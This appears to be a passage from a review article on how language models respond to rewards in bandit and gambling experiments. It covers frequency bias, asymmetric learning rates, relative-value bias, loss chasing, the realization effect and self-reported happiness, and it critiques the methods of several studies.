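Another of their models behaved differently when rewards were negative because its supervised fine-tuning had used only tasks with rewards of 0 or 1. On tasks with negative rewards, it made systematic arithmetic errors, and its choices often didn't follow from its own calculations. Someone who saw only those choices might wrongly conclude that losses had unsettled it.

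Training on a mixture of games can produce a more general ability to learn from experience. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. The model played each game three times in a row with the earlier attempts still in its context. Its reward was the total number of successes, so it could benefit from using the first attempt to gather information, as with Wang and colleagues' recurrent agents.

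The models were tested on two games that were not in the training set: finding a way through a maze and guessing a hidden sequence in Mastermind. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on the third attempt.

| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None on these games | 22% | 27% |
| Same games, rewarded one attempt at a time | 45% | 21% |
| Same games, rewarded over three attempts | 55% | 59% |

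A version with 14 billion parameters matched GPT-5.2 on the two games. The comparison slightly overstates this version's performance, because its results come from the training checkpoint that did best on the third attempt.

Lin and colleagues also counted how many new places the 8-billion-parameter model visited in a maze after failing on its first attempt. The untrained model visited 1.64 on average, the model rewarded one attempt at a time, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, visited 4.11, and the model rewarded over three attempts visited 4.69. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore accounts for most of the increase. A maze route that led nowhere once will lead nowhere again, so the extra exploration could reflect only knowledge about particular routes. But this kind of training also rewards a model for changing its approach after it fails, and a model that learned to do this generally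 might explore more even after failures that contained no useful information. The maze results can't show whether this happens, because every failure there was informative.

### Loaded names and negative rewards

The words in a bandit task give a language model expectations that an ordinary algorithm doesn't have. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on three arms that always paid 75, 50 and 25 points. They scaled regret from 0, for always choosing the best arm, to 1, for always choosing the worst. UCB scored 0.15, the score a player would get in a ten-turn game by trying each arm once and then staying with the best.

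When the arms had meaningless names such as "f4tjo5" and the prompt described the task as a bandit, Gemini's regret was also 0.15, Qwen3's was 0.16 and OLMo's was 0.29. So some recent models explore well in a simple task without noise. But when the best arm was named "Lowest" and the worst "Highest", regret rose to 0.79 for Qwen3 and OLMo and to 0.27 for Gemini. These models often chose the arm with the attractive name and never found out what rewards the others gave.

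The level of reward also affected the models' choices. The researchers subtracted 100 from every reward, so the arms gave −25, −50 and −75. Changing every arm equally doesn't affect UCB, but the language models tried more arms. In a second experiment, the program fixed the first choice and varied its reward from −2 to 2. Qwen3 and OLMo were much more likely to switch on the next turn when the reward was below zero. Gemini showed this effect only in the clothes-recommendation scenario.

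This is close to the test suggested earlier for decision-pretrained transformers. A fixed expected reward for untried arms would explain the result as well as a tendency to switch arms after bad outcomes would. If that expected reward is about zero, a model should stay with an arm that yields 75 and leave one that yields −25. Austin and colleagues similarly suggest that the models learned an expected scale of rewards from their training text. Their main results come from only ten runs per condition.

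The model's initial expectations would be less able to explain switching that continued after it had tried all three arms. Each arm's reward was fixed, so by then the context would contain the exact reward for every arm, and initial expectations would no longer be useful. The study measured exploration by the number of different arms tried, which can't exceed three, so this measure can't show whether negative rewards made the model keep switching after that point.

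### Repeating whatever is frequent

A model can also seem to respond to its reward history without using the rewards. Schmied and colleagues gave the Gemma models histories of random choices among ten arms and then repeated the last choice up to 100 times. The smallest model chose the most frequent arm 96% of the time, even when that arm gave low rewards. They call this frequency bias and suspect it comes from training on text, where repeating a common pattern is often a good prediction. The largest model chose the most frequent arm only 14% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance.

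The most frequent arm in these histories was also the most recent one, so the smallest model may have been repeating its last choice rather than the most frequent one. Either habit would cause the same problem for an experimenter. Reinforcement learning reduced the smallest model's rate of choosing the frequent arm from 70% to 35% when there were at most ten repetitions, but the rate stayed high when there were many.

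This matters because a sensible player repeats choices that pay and moves away from choices that don't. Rewards and repetition therefore go together in most records. Consider a copying rule that ignores rewards and picks arm A with probability

$$\frac{N_A + 1}{N_A + N_B + 2}$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ count how often each arm appears in the record. After a winning run, the record might contain nine choices of A and one of B, and the copier picks A 83% of the time. After a losing run in which the player kept switching, the record might contain five choices of each, and the copier picks A 50% of the time. It seems to become loyal after success and adventurous after failure, as an animal in a good or bad mood might, but it would do exactly the same if every reward in the record were missing.

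A transformer trained on an expert's data might learn to copy the choices recorded in its context. If those choices are its own, copying reinforces them, so chance differences at the start can grow into a lasting preference. The model may then neglect the best arm for long periods, which an observer could mistake for learning too much from early rewards. When researchers fit learning rules to such choices, the repetition can also look like a tendency to learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones.

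A summarised history reduces the risk of copying because it names each arm only once, although the model can still favour the arm with the highest count. With a raw history, researchers can test for copying by keeping every choice the same and changing only the rewards. After nine choices of A and one of B, the copier would pick A 83% of the time, whether A had been rewarded on all nine turns or on none.

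## Unequal learning from good and bad outcomes

A learner that does use its rewards can still weight good and bad results unequally. If it raises its estimate of an arm a lot after a win but lowers it only a little after a loss, it will come to overrate that arm. Psychologists call this an optimism bias. It is easy to confuse with a good mood, because both make a learner slow to react to bad results.

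### Two learning rates

The basic bandit learner, which psychologists call the Rescorla–Wagner model, corrects its estimates with a single learning rate $\alpha$. The unequal version has two:

$$Q_a \leftarrow Q_a + \begin{cases} \alpha^+ (r - Q_a) & \text{if } r > Q_a \\ \alpha^- (r - Q_a) & \text{if } r < Q_a \end{cases}$$

The rate $\alpha^+$ applies when the reward prediction error is positive, and $\alpha^-$ when it is negative.

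Suppose an arm pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, with $\alpha^+$ at 0.3 and $\alpha^-$ at 0.1. The estimate stops drifting when the average upward correction equals the average downward one:

$$0.5 \times 0.3 \times (1 - Q) = 0.5 \times 0.1 \times Q \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q = 0.75$$

From there, a win raises the estimate to 0.825 and a loss lowers it to 0.675. With equal rates it would settle around 0.50, the arm's true average. For an arm that wins with probability $p$, the estimate settles around

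$$\frac{p\,\alpha^+}{p\,\alpha^+ + (1-p)\,\alpha^-}$$

*Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) proves more generally that a learner with unequal learning rates converges to an expectile, a kind of average that gives different weights to results above and below it.

### Optimism about chosen options

Researchers who study a language model through its choices can't see its estimates, so they look for the learning rates and the value of $\beta$ that make those choices most likely. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) did this with Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*.

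The first prompt described four casinos, each with two slot machines that paid 50 cents or nothing. Both machines won 25% of the time in one casino and 75% of the time in another. In the remaining two, one machine won 75% of the time and the other 25%. Claude visited each casino 24 times, in random order, and saw the result only for the machine it chose. Over 50 runs, the fitted learning rates averaged 0.87 for positive prediction errors and 0.10 for negative ones. People in an earlier experiment with the same design showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

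With these rates, a single win is hard to undo. If a win counts as 1, one win raises an estimate of 0.50 to 0.94. It then takes six losses in a row to bring the estimate back below 0.50.

In the second task, the record also showed what the other machine would have paid. Claude again learned more from positive errors about the machine it had chosen, but it learned more from negative errors about the machine it hadn't. Both biases favour the choice already made, which is confirmation bias. The reversal is evidence against a good mood that made every result seem better, because that would have raised the estimates for both machines.

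The prompt for the third task attributed some turns to another player. On Claude's own turns, the fitted rates were 0.35 and 0.08. On the other player's turns, a single rate fitted Claude's behaviour best, so the asymmetry disappeared when the prompt implied that Claude had not made the choice. The rate for positive errors was also much lower than in the first task. These rates therefore depend on the task and shouldn't be treated as fixed traits of a model.

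### Does the asymmetry maximise reward?

Schubert and colleagues argue that an optimism bias was rational in their tasks. They trained small transformers by meta-reinforcement learning on similar tasks, with each machine's win rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. These agents earned more than Claude or the human participants, and the same fitting procedure found the same three patterns in their choices. Because the agents had been trained to maximise reward, the asymmetry seemed to be part of a good strategy.

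This argument has a weakness. When win rates are independent and uniform, the ideal estimate for a machine is

$$\frac{\text{wins} + 1}{\text{pulls} + 2}$$

which gives wins and losses equal weight. If the agents were close to ideal, their estimates should not have been biased at all. The asymmetry may instead come from describing them with fixed learning rates. After 15 wins and 5 losses, the ideal estimate is 0.73, and another loss only lowers it to 0.70. The agent sensibly stays with the machine. A model with fixed rates can reproduce this only if $\alpha^-$ is low, and it may still need a high $\alpha^+$ to reproduce the agent's fast learning at the start.

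The agents' training also discounted future rewards by 20% per step, so a reward five steps away counted for about a third of an immediate one. This gave them less reason to retest a machine they had rejected.

Simulated evolution provides better evidence that a real asymmetry can help. In *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024) started with 1,000 simple learners whose learning rates and other settings varied at random. In each generation the learners made 160 choices between two arms, after which the worst 5% were removed and the best 5% duplicated. After 200 generations, optimistic learners had prevailed in every repeat of six stable environments. In a seventh, where the arms had win rates of 45% and 95%, pessimistic learners prevailed in 64% of repeats. Pessimistic learners prevailed in every repeat when the two arms swapped win rates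 31 times during the task, because a loss then often meant that the arms had swapped.

Hoxha and colleagues suggest that a suitable bias exaggerates the difference between arms, which protects the learner against bad luck. The formula for where estimates settle shows when this works:

| Win rates of the two arms | True gap | Gap for an optimist (0.3 and 0.1) | Gap for a pessimist (0.1 and 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
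| 5% and 55% | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 25% and 75% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 45% and 95% | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.65 |

Optimism helps when rewards are scarce, and pessimism helps when they are plentiful. But optimists won every time in the middle environment, where these rates would shrink the gap, so exaggerated differences can't fully explain their success there. Optimists are also slower to abandon a good arm after a few unlucky losses, which may matter more.

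### Learning or repetition

The copying described earlier can also look like unequal learning, because a fitted model with no term for repetition can only fit the repeated choices with a low $\alpha^-$. Hoxha and colleagues' learners had such a term, which tracked how often they had recently chosen each arm. Schubert and colleagues fitted models without one, although they acknowledge that another process could have produced their results.

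Repetition could also explain why the asymmetry disappeared for the other player's turns. Those turns were split equally between the two machines, so copying them would have favoured neither. On its own turns, Claude could choose one machine more often, and copying those choices would then reinforce the imbalance.

Language models' behaviour in other settings does seem to depend on who made a choice. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that models tended to keep an initial answer they could see, but that this tendency disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. They were therefore not just anchored to any answer in the context. But keeping to one's own earlier choices is different from learning more from good results than from bad ones, and the casino tasks can't separate the two. The earlier test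 for copying could separate them, because it changes only the rewards in the record.

### Evidence from other models

Models other than Claude showed the asymmetry too. In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) ran the four-casino task on 35 language models. They report a very strong optimism bias in six of the seven well-known models they highlight, including GPT-4 but not Google's text-bison. They used the same kind of fit, so repetition could have affected these results too.

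Nobody appears to have published a similar two-rate analysis of models from 2025 or 2026. The closest follow-up is *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), which gave GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek two-armed bandit tasks of 100 turns. At the least random setting, the models switched arms after no more than 10% of losses. When both arms won 25% of the time, one arm received at least 80% of the choices in at least 90% of runs.

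Wang, Ward and Zhang fitted a single learning rate, so they did not test for an asymmetry. The rate was low, between 0.09 and 0.33, and $\beta$ was nearly always at the top of the range they allowed. Slow learning and almost deterministic choice can describe the same slowness to switch that Schubert and colleagues attribute to a low $\alpha^-$. Newer models can still be slow to switch after losses, but the cause is uncertain.

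Outside reward tasks, the asymmetry can reverse. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), models revised their estimates of a patient's risk more after signs that the patient was getting worse than after matching signs of improvement. The difference was 4.8 percentage points for subtle evidence and 19.7 for strong evidence. The task involved neither choices nor rewards, but the result makes it less likely that language models have a general tendency to give good news more weight.

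### Better than its neighbour

A learner can also misjudge an option by comparing it only with the alternative beside it. *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) tested this with eight slot machines in four fixed pairs. The machines in the first pair paid $15 and $18 on average, those in the second $21 and $24, and so on up to $33 and $36. Payouts varied by only about a dollar. The model chose five times from each pair, and a record in the prompt listed what both machines had paid. It then chose between every possible pair of machines, with the full record still in the prompt but no new results added.

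The important choices were between the better machine from a low-paying pair and the worse machine from a higher-paying pair. For example, the $18 machine had usually paid more than the machine it was paired with, while the $21 machine had usually paid less than its partner, but the $21 machine paid more than the $18 one.

Hayes and colleagues tested four models, of which GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70B learned the original pairs well enough to analyse. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo chose the better-paying machine in the 30 runs of each version.

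| Prompt | $21 over $18 | $27 over $24 | $33 over $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17% | 13% | 13% |
| Rate feelings about each machine first | 30% | 20% | 27% |
| Estimate each machine's payout first | 97% | 100% | 80% |
| Record states which machine paid more, and by how much | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Record lists each result on its own line | 87% | 80% | 80% |

With the standard prompt, GPT-4 Turbo usually chose the machine that paid less. It made this mistake less often when more money was at stake, and chose the $33 machine over the $18 one 90% of the time. Llama-2-70B chose almost at random when the difference was $3. But when the record explicitly stated the comparisons, it chose the $18 machine over the $33 one in 24 of 30 runs.

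Asking the models to estimate payouts first nearly eliminated the bias. The prompt already contained the information they needed, but they didn't use it well until directed to. Repetition can't explain this bias because the record did not show which machine the model had chosen.

The models' ratings of their feelings followed the same pattern, with higher ratings for machines that had done better than their neighbours. The models based both the ratings and their choices on the same record, so the ratings aren't independent evidence of an emotional state.

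*Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) extended the test to five tasks and four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-70B and Mixtral 8x7B), with 1,200 runs in total. A significant bias towards relative winners appeared in two of the five tasks with the standard prompt, and in four when the record included explicit comparisons. Adding the comparisons raised accuracy on the original pairs from 75% to 82% but lowered it on the later choices from 77% to 73%.

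They described the models' behaviour with a learner that values each result as

$$v = (1 - \omega)\,x_{\text{abs}} + \omega\,x_{\text{rel}}$$

where $x_{\text{abs}}$ places the result on a scale from the worst to the best result so far, $x_{\text{rel}}$ places it on a scale from the worst to the best result of that turn, and $\omega$ is the weight on the second scale. In the eight-machine task, if we ignore the small variations in payout, the $18 machine scores 0.14 on the first scale and the $21 machine scores 0.29. On the second, the $18 machine scores 1 and the $21 machine scores 0. The learner prefers the $18 machine whenever $\omega$ is above 0.125, but it would take an $\omega$ above 0.42 for it to prefer that machine to the $33 one.

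The average fitted weight on relative value, $\omega$, was 0.13 with the standard prompt and 0.26 with comparisons. A weight this small is therefore enough to reverse close decisions, but usually not decisions between options with very different payouts.

The fits also gave a higher learning rate for results that confirmed the models' choices (0.48) than for results that went against them (0.17), which seems to support Schubert and colleagues. But the standard prompt listed both machines' results neutrally, so it is hard to see how the models could have identified which results confirmed their choices. The gap may again reflect something else, such as preferences firmer than a fixed-rate learner's.

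Hayes and colleagues also tested Gemma-7B, a model trained only on next-token prediction, on the eight-machine task. An ideal player would choose the option with the higher relative value 62.5% of the time. Gemma chose it 61% of the time with the standard prompt, which is no sign of bias, and 91% of the time with explicit comparisons. Next-token training alone can therefore produce the bias, at least when the comparisons are explicit.

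The researchers then looked at the 3,072 units in the model's final hidden layer just before it named a machine. With the standard prompt, the difference in relative value between the two machines predicted activity in 3% of units, and the difference in absolute value predicted activity in 19%. When the prompt included comparisons, these figures were 72% and 2%. The prompt therefore changed which information was available near the output, but this doesn't show that those units caused the choices. The final layer also reflects the choice the model is about to make, and the researchers didn't alter the activations to test whether the choices changed.

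### Responding to the last payoff

Two learners can look alike on average even when they respond to results in very different ways. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with 110 people on four tasks of 100 turns. After each choice, players saw the payoff from both options.

In one task, the safe option always gave 0 points. The risky option gave 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, for an average of −0.1. People took the risky option on 71% of turns, and the models took it on 74% to 90%, depending on the model and how the prompt presented the history. Both people and models seemed to give the rare loss too little weight.

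After a big loss, the models nearly always avoided the risky option on the next turn, but by the turn after that they behaved almost as if the loss had never happened. People's reaction was weakest three turns after the loss and then grew stronger for several more turns. People, but not the models, were also more likely to change options after any surprise. Among people who had just played safe, 58% took the risky option after seeing it lose 10 points, compared with 48% after seeing it win 1.

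The simple rule of choosing whichever option paid more on the last turn accounts for much of what the models did. Averaged over the four tasks, it matched 78% to 91% of their choices and 67% of people's. In the task with the rare loss, it matched 98% of GPT-4o mini's choices when each prompt contained the full history. The risky option in that task pays more on 90% of turns, so a player following the rule takes it 90% of the time without weighing the rare loss.

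These models changed their choices quickly, whereas those in Wang, Ward and Zhang's experiment hardly ever switched after a loss. The experiments differed in both the models and the feedback. When the record includes both payoffs, the last turn usually shows which arm did better, but when it includes only the chosen arm's payoff, a loss doesn't show whether the other arm would have done better. The tendency to stay with an arm after a loss may therefore depend as much on the task as on the model.

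The shift away from the risky option lasted one turn and ended after the next ordinary payoff. It could look like caution after a loss, but a lasting change in attitude should have continued beyond that payoff. Finding out whether wins and losses have longer effects on risk taking would require experiments designed for that question.

### Why this is not yet a task-wide shift

All three biases distort what a model learns about particular options. Unequal learning rates inflate the estimated value of an option that has been rewarded, but a reward from that option doesn't change the estimate for an untried one. A model that follows the last reward favours whichever option produced it.

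Relative values would stay the same if both machines in a pair paid $10 more, so they don't reflect how favourable the pair is overall. They even work against a general sense of favourability, because good results from one machine lower the relative value of the other, whereas in the earlier example of rich and poor tasks, good results from one arm raised the estimate for the other.

These biases could coexist with a task-wide shift, but the fitted models could not have detected one caused by a run of luck, because they keep the learning rates, and in most cases $\beta$, fixed throughout a task. Some of Hayes and colleagues' fits let $\beta$ differ between phases, and it was lower in the test phase than in the learning phase. But that change coincided with the end of feedback, not with a run of wins or losses. A model could instead let $\beta$ or the learning rates depend on recent reward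 from all options, much as Wittmann and colleagues included the general supply of juice when they modelled their macaques' choices.

An experiment could separate the two more directly. The record would begin with a run of either wins or losses on machines A and B, followed by a long set of results for machines C and D that is the same in both cases. The model would then choose between C and D. Neither unequal learning about A and B nor a habit of following the last payoff should change this choice. The model could reasonably infer from A and B how generous the casino is, but that inference should matter little given the long record for C and D. If the model chose the better of C and D less consistently after losses on A and B than after wins, the losses would have affected more than its estimates of A and B.

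## Whether wins and losses change later risk taking

Past results are evidence when a model is working out which slot machine pays best, but not when the prompt states the odds. A coin toss for $10 is the same gamble after five losses as after five wins, so if a model accepts it more readily in one case, something besides the gamble's estimated value is affecting its choice. Gambling tasks are therefore a natural place to look for a task-wide shift. The effect of past results is hard to isolate, though, because a player who has lost also has less money to bet with and may be further from a goal.

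### What people do after winning and losing

Some people chase their losses, staking more to win the money back. People may also take more risk with money they have just won, as if it still belonged to the casino. Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson wrote about this house-money effect in 1990. Studies have disagreed about whether losing makes people take more risk or less.

In 2016 the economist Alex Imas proposed that how much risk people take after a loss depends on whether they have settled it. Walsh and Barkett summarise the evidence for this "realization effect" in *Representation Without Control* (2026). People took more risk while a loss was still open (a "paper" loss) and less once the money had changed hands. Later work found the same pattern in casino records. It also found a version for gains, but only when the gamble offered a small chance of a large prize.

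Prospect theory, a standard account of how people value gains and losses, can explain the effect. Under commonly cited estimates, a gain of $x$ has a value of $x^{0.88}$ and a loss of $x$ has a value of $-2.25\,x^{0.88}$. Suppose someone who is $10 down can toss a coin to win or lose $10. If the loss is still open, they count the possible outcomes as breaking even or being $20 down, so the toss is worth −15.7 on average. Stopping at $10 down is worth −17.1, so they toss. If they have settled the loss and are counting from zero, the toss is worth −4.7 on average and refusing is worth 0, so they refuse.

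In Vinckier and colleagues' experiment, people in a better mood accepted more challenges. A model that worked the same way would take more risk after winning, which matches the house-money effect, and less risk after losing, which is the opposite of loss chasing.

### A slot machine that loses money

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six language models $100 to play a slot machine. Each bet had a 30% chance of returning three times the stake, so bets lost 10% on average and the best strategy was not to play. They use "addiction" to mean only behaviour that matches clinical signs of problem gambling, such as chasing losses.

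Each model played 1,600 games in which every bet was $10 and 1,600 in which it chose a stake between $5 and $100. A game ended when the model stopped or ran out of money. The prompt could include any combination of five additions: the payout, the win rate, a hint about hidden patterns, an instruction to set a target and an instruction to maximise reward.

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, chosen bets | Bet again after first loss, fixed | Bet again after first loss, chosen |
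|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 21.3% | 68.1% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 6.3% | 73.5% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 91.6% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 89.0% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | 81.8% | 98.0% |

Part of this contrast comes from the design. Losing $100 in $10 bets takes at least ten rounds, and the models with fixed bets played between 1.8 and 9.0 rounds on average. Also, of Gemini's 769 bankruptcies when it chose its own bets, 320 happened on the first bet, before any win or loss could have influenced it.

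In a further test of three models, Lee and colleagues made the comparison fairer by giving both arms the same maximum bet. One arm staked the maximum every round, and the other could stake any amount up to it. With all five additions in the prompt, models went bankrupt more often when they chose the stake, by 7 to 45 percentage points across maximums from $10 to $70. With none of the additions, two of the three models never went bankrupt in either arm.

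### Betting after a loss

Lee and colleagues also measured how models react to wins and losses, which bankruptcy rates don't show. They calculated how much the share of its balance that a model staked rose from one round to the next, counting any fall as zero. When models chose how much to bet, the share rose by 58% after a loss and by 28% after a win. With fixed $10 bets, it rose by 10% after a loss, only because the balance had shrunk.

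This looks like loss chasing with some house-money betting, but a player who ignored every result could produce a similar pattern. Suppose a player with $100 stakes either $10 or $20 at random each round. The stake sometimes doubles by chance, and the measure counts falls as zero, so they don't offset the increases. The player's average rise would be 40% after a loss and 17% after a win. The models may well have reacted to their losses, but these figures can't show by how much.

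Another experiment with Llama gave the model more control over its bets in stages:

| How the stake is set | Bankrupt | Bet again after first loss | Average stake | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program stakes $70 every round | 2% | 18% | $67.80 | 1.0 |
| Model picks once, up to $70 | 5% | 45% | $36.60 | 1.9 |
| Model picks every round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | $30.90 | 15.9 |
| Model picks every round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | $31.10 | 15.1 |

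Lee and colleagues conclude that choosing a new stake after a loss makes loss chasing possible. The model kept playing for much longer when it could change its stake, but it also staked less per round. In a game that loses money on average, a player who never stops will eventually go broke, whether or not losses affect their betting.

The gambles available after a loss also differed between the first and third rows. A model that had lost $70 under the first rule had to stake its last $30 to continue, whereas under the third it could stake a few dollars. Its caution under the first rule may have been a reasonable response to the larger stake.

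Two matched histories would isolate the effect of recent luck. Suppose each $10 bet either gains $20 or loses the stake. A win followed by two losses takes the balance from $100 to $120, $110 and back to $100. Two losses followed by a win take it from $100 to $90, $80 and back to $100. The bets, the number of wins and the final balance are the same in both histories. If the prompt also states the odds, any consistent difference in the next stake must come from the order of the results.

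Lee and colleagues changed the stakes in two of the models by altering the models' activations. They calculated a direction as the average difference in activations between rounds with unusually high and unusually low stakes, after allowing for the balance and the round number. Adding this direction to the activations, a technique called steering, raised the stakes in both models. Removing it from Gemma's activations lowered the average stake from 6.6% of the balance to 2.8%.

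In Gemma, adding the direction had a somewhat stronger effect after losses than after wins. The effect was again measured as a share of the balance, and an extra dollar is a larger share of $90 than of $120, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that a loss makes the model readier to gamble.

### Talk of winning the money back

The models often wrote about recovering losses in their reasoning. Lee and colleagues searched this reasoning for phrases such as "win back" and "recoup". In five of the six models, these phrases were more common after a loss when the model could choose its bet than when the bet was fixed, by 5 to 18 percentage points.

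A phrase count can't distinguish a plan to chase losses from a warning against it. One of the paper's examples, from GPT-4.1 mini, mentions the temptation to recover three losses with a bigger bet, then warns that this could use up its funds. The examples of house-money reasoning are also weak, because in two of the three the model had no winnings to gamble with. Both models started with $100, and one had $100 in the first round while the other had $80 in the second.

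### Goals and other instructions

The instruction to set a target had a large effect of its own. Lee and colleagues tested it in an investment game where models could leave or choose among three gambles with the same average loss but different levels of risk. The instruction raised the bankruptcy rate across the six models from about 19% to 36%, while an instruction to maximise reward made almost no difference. The rate rose by 24.5 percentage points in the four commercial models but by only 2 points in the two open ones, and the smaller increase could have been due to chance.

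A target balance can make bets grow after losses even if the player's attitude to risk stays the same. Suppose a player with $100 on the slot machine wants to reach $120. A winning bet gains twice the stake, so a $10 bet is enough to get there in one win. If they lose, they have $90 and need a $15 bet. If they lose again, they need a $22.50 bet. Each bet is 50% larger than the last, which looks like loss chasing but follows from the fixed target.

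When told to set a target, the models raised it during 25% to 37% of games, counting only targets they stated outright. Even so, the instruction could change bet sizes a great deal. In one set of slot-machine decisions, Gemma staked 5% of its balance on average without the instruction and 22% with it.

Other instructions reduced the risk taking. Across five models, letting the model choose its stake raised the bankruptcy rate by an average of 22 percentage points over fixed bets. When the prompt explained that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best, the difference fell to 8 points. For Llama, it fell from 76 points to 40. The betting format and the instructions therefore explain much of the gambling in this study, but the separate effect of winning or losing remains unmeasured.

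### Open and settled losses

Walsh and Barkett tested the realization effect directly, with short descriptions instead of a game. Each prompt described a gain or loss that was either still open or already settled. The model then gave a wager for its next session, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, and a preferred level of risk, from 1 to 5. The dataset has 54,450 responses from 25 models.

The descriptions affected the models' risk taking, but only partly in the way they affect people's. Larger settled losses led to higher wagers than a small settled loss did, whereas people take less risk after settled losses. Large open losses also raised wagers, which fits the human pattern. Open gains raised the preferred level of risk but lowered wagers, so this result doesn't clearly support a house-money effect.

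The realization effect is a difference between open and settled losses of the same size, but the main analysis tests it indirectly, by comparing open outcomes with breaking even and settled outcomes with a small settled loss. Large numbers in the prompt may also have raised wagers, though that can't be the whole explanation, because open gains lowered wagers.

Walsh and Barkett then looked for the distinction between settled and open outcomes in Gemma 3 4B's activations. Using 756 matched pairs of prompts, they subtracted the average activations for open outcomes from those for settled ones to get a direction. In 91% of another 756 pairs, the prompt with the settled outcome scored higher along this direction, so the activations contained information about whether an outcome was settled.

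However, this information didn't seem to control the model's gambling. Steering in either direction raised the average wager, by 7 to 15 francs towards "settled" and by 12 francs towards "open". The median change was zero in every case. Within matched pairs, bigger differences along the direction also didn't go with bigger differences in wagers.

A follow-up check makes this null result harder to interpret. Steering barely changed the model's answers when it was asked whether an outcome was open or settled. Steering one way raised the share of "settled" answers from 14% to 20%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12%. The steering may have been too weak to affect much of anything, so stronger steering might still change the wagers.

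Unrealised gains seem to affect AI agents that trade assets. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports a disposition effect, the tendency to sell assets that have risen in value and keep those that have fallen. The effect remained after the analysis controlled for how the agents expected the assets to perform. But it depends on what the agent paid for each asset, so it doesn't show that a gain on one asset makes the agent take more risk with the others.

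### A gambler with a persona

*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) tested whether GPT-4.1 would change its view of a slot machine as results came in. The model played as a rich person starting with $10,000, a middle-income person with $500 or a poor person with $50. The machine's odds were hidden, and winning bets returned twice the stake. In each round the model decided whether to play, chose a bet and rated the risk from 0 to 100.

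GPT-4.1 played an average of 37 rounds as the poor person and one as the rich person. The prompts encouraged this difference by telling the poor person to take calculated risks and the rich person to preserve their wealth. The poor person's risk ratings had almost no correlation with the round number (0.03). Dubedy concludes that the model hardly updated its beliefs.

That doesn't follow from this correlation. On a fair machine, wins and losses come at a similar rate throughout, so even an ideal learner's ratings need not rise or fall steadily over 50 rounds. A better test would compare the ratings with the recent results. There is also some evidence that the model learned from those results. It rated a machine with a 50% win rate as fairer than one with a 35% win rate (60 against 54 out of 100), although the prompt gave neither figure.

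The middle-income persona bet about $30 after two or more wins in a row and $25 after losses. Dubedy attributes this to a mistaken belief in winning streaks. But when the odds are hidden, a run of wins is evidence that the machine pays well. Changes in the player's balance could also explain the difference. Starting from $500, a player who always stakes 5% of their money would bet about $27.50 after two wins and $22.50 after two losses.

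### Ratings of happiness

If outcomes have a lasting effect on a model, its own reports might show it. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 a task with 90 choices between a guaranteed amount and a gamble with two equally likely results. Every two or three choices, the model rated its happiness from 0 to 100. Each model completed the task 30 times, and the researchers compared the results with those of 747 people.

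They described the ratings with an equation developed for people:

$$H_t = w_0 + w_1\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}\,\mathrm{CR}_j + w_2\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}\,\mathrm{EV}_j + w_3\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}\,\mathrm{RPE}_j$$

$H_t$ is happiness after trial $t$, and $w_0$ is its baseline. $\mathrm{CR}_j$ is the certain amount if the model chose it on trial $j$. If the model gambled instead, $\mathrm{EV}_j$ is the gamble's average payout and $\mathrm{RPE}_j$ is the reward prediction error, which is the actual payout minus that average. Terms for the option not chosen are zero. The other weights set how strongly each kind of event affects happiness.

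The decay factor $\gamma$ determines how long an event matters. An outcome from ten trials back keeps 35% of its original weight if $\gamma$ is 0.9, but only 0.1% if it is 0.5. The fitted value was higher in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5, and higher still in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, where it was above the human level. The newer models' ratings therefore depended on a longer stretch of past outcomes. All four models also had a higher baseline than people.

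A lasting mood isn't the only possible reason for a high decay factor. If a model can see its earlier ratings, it might simply adjust the last one to reflect the latest result. With $x_t$ as that result, this gives

$$H_t = a + \gamma H_{t-1} + w\,x_t \quad\Rightarrow\quad H_t \approx \frac{a}{1-\gamma} + w\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}x_j$$

once the effect of the starting value has faded. The second expression has the same form as the happiness equation. A model that anchored on its previous answer would thus appear to have a long emotional memory, even if the earlier outcomes no longer affected it in any other way.

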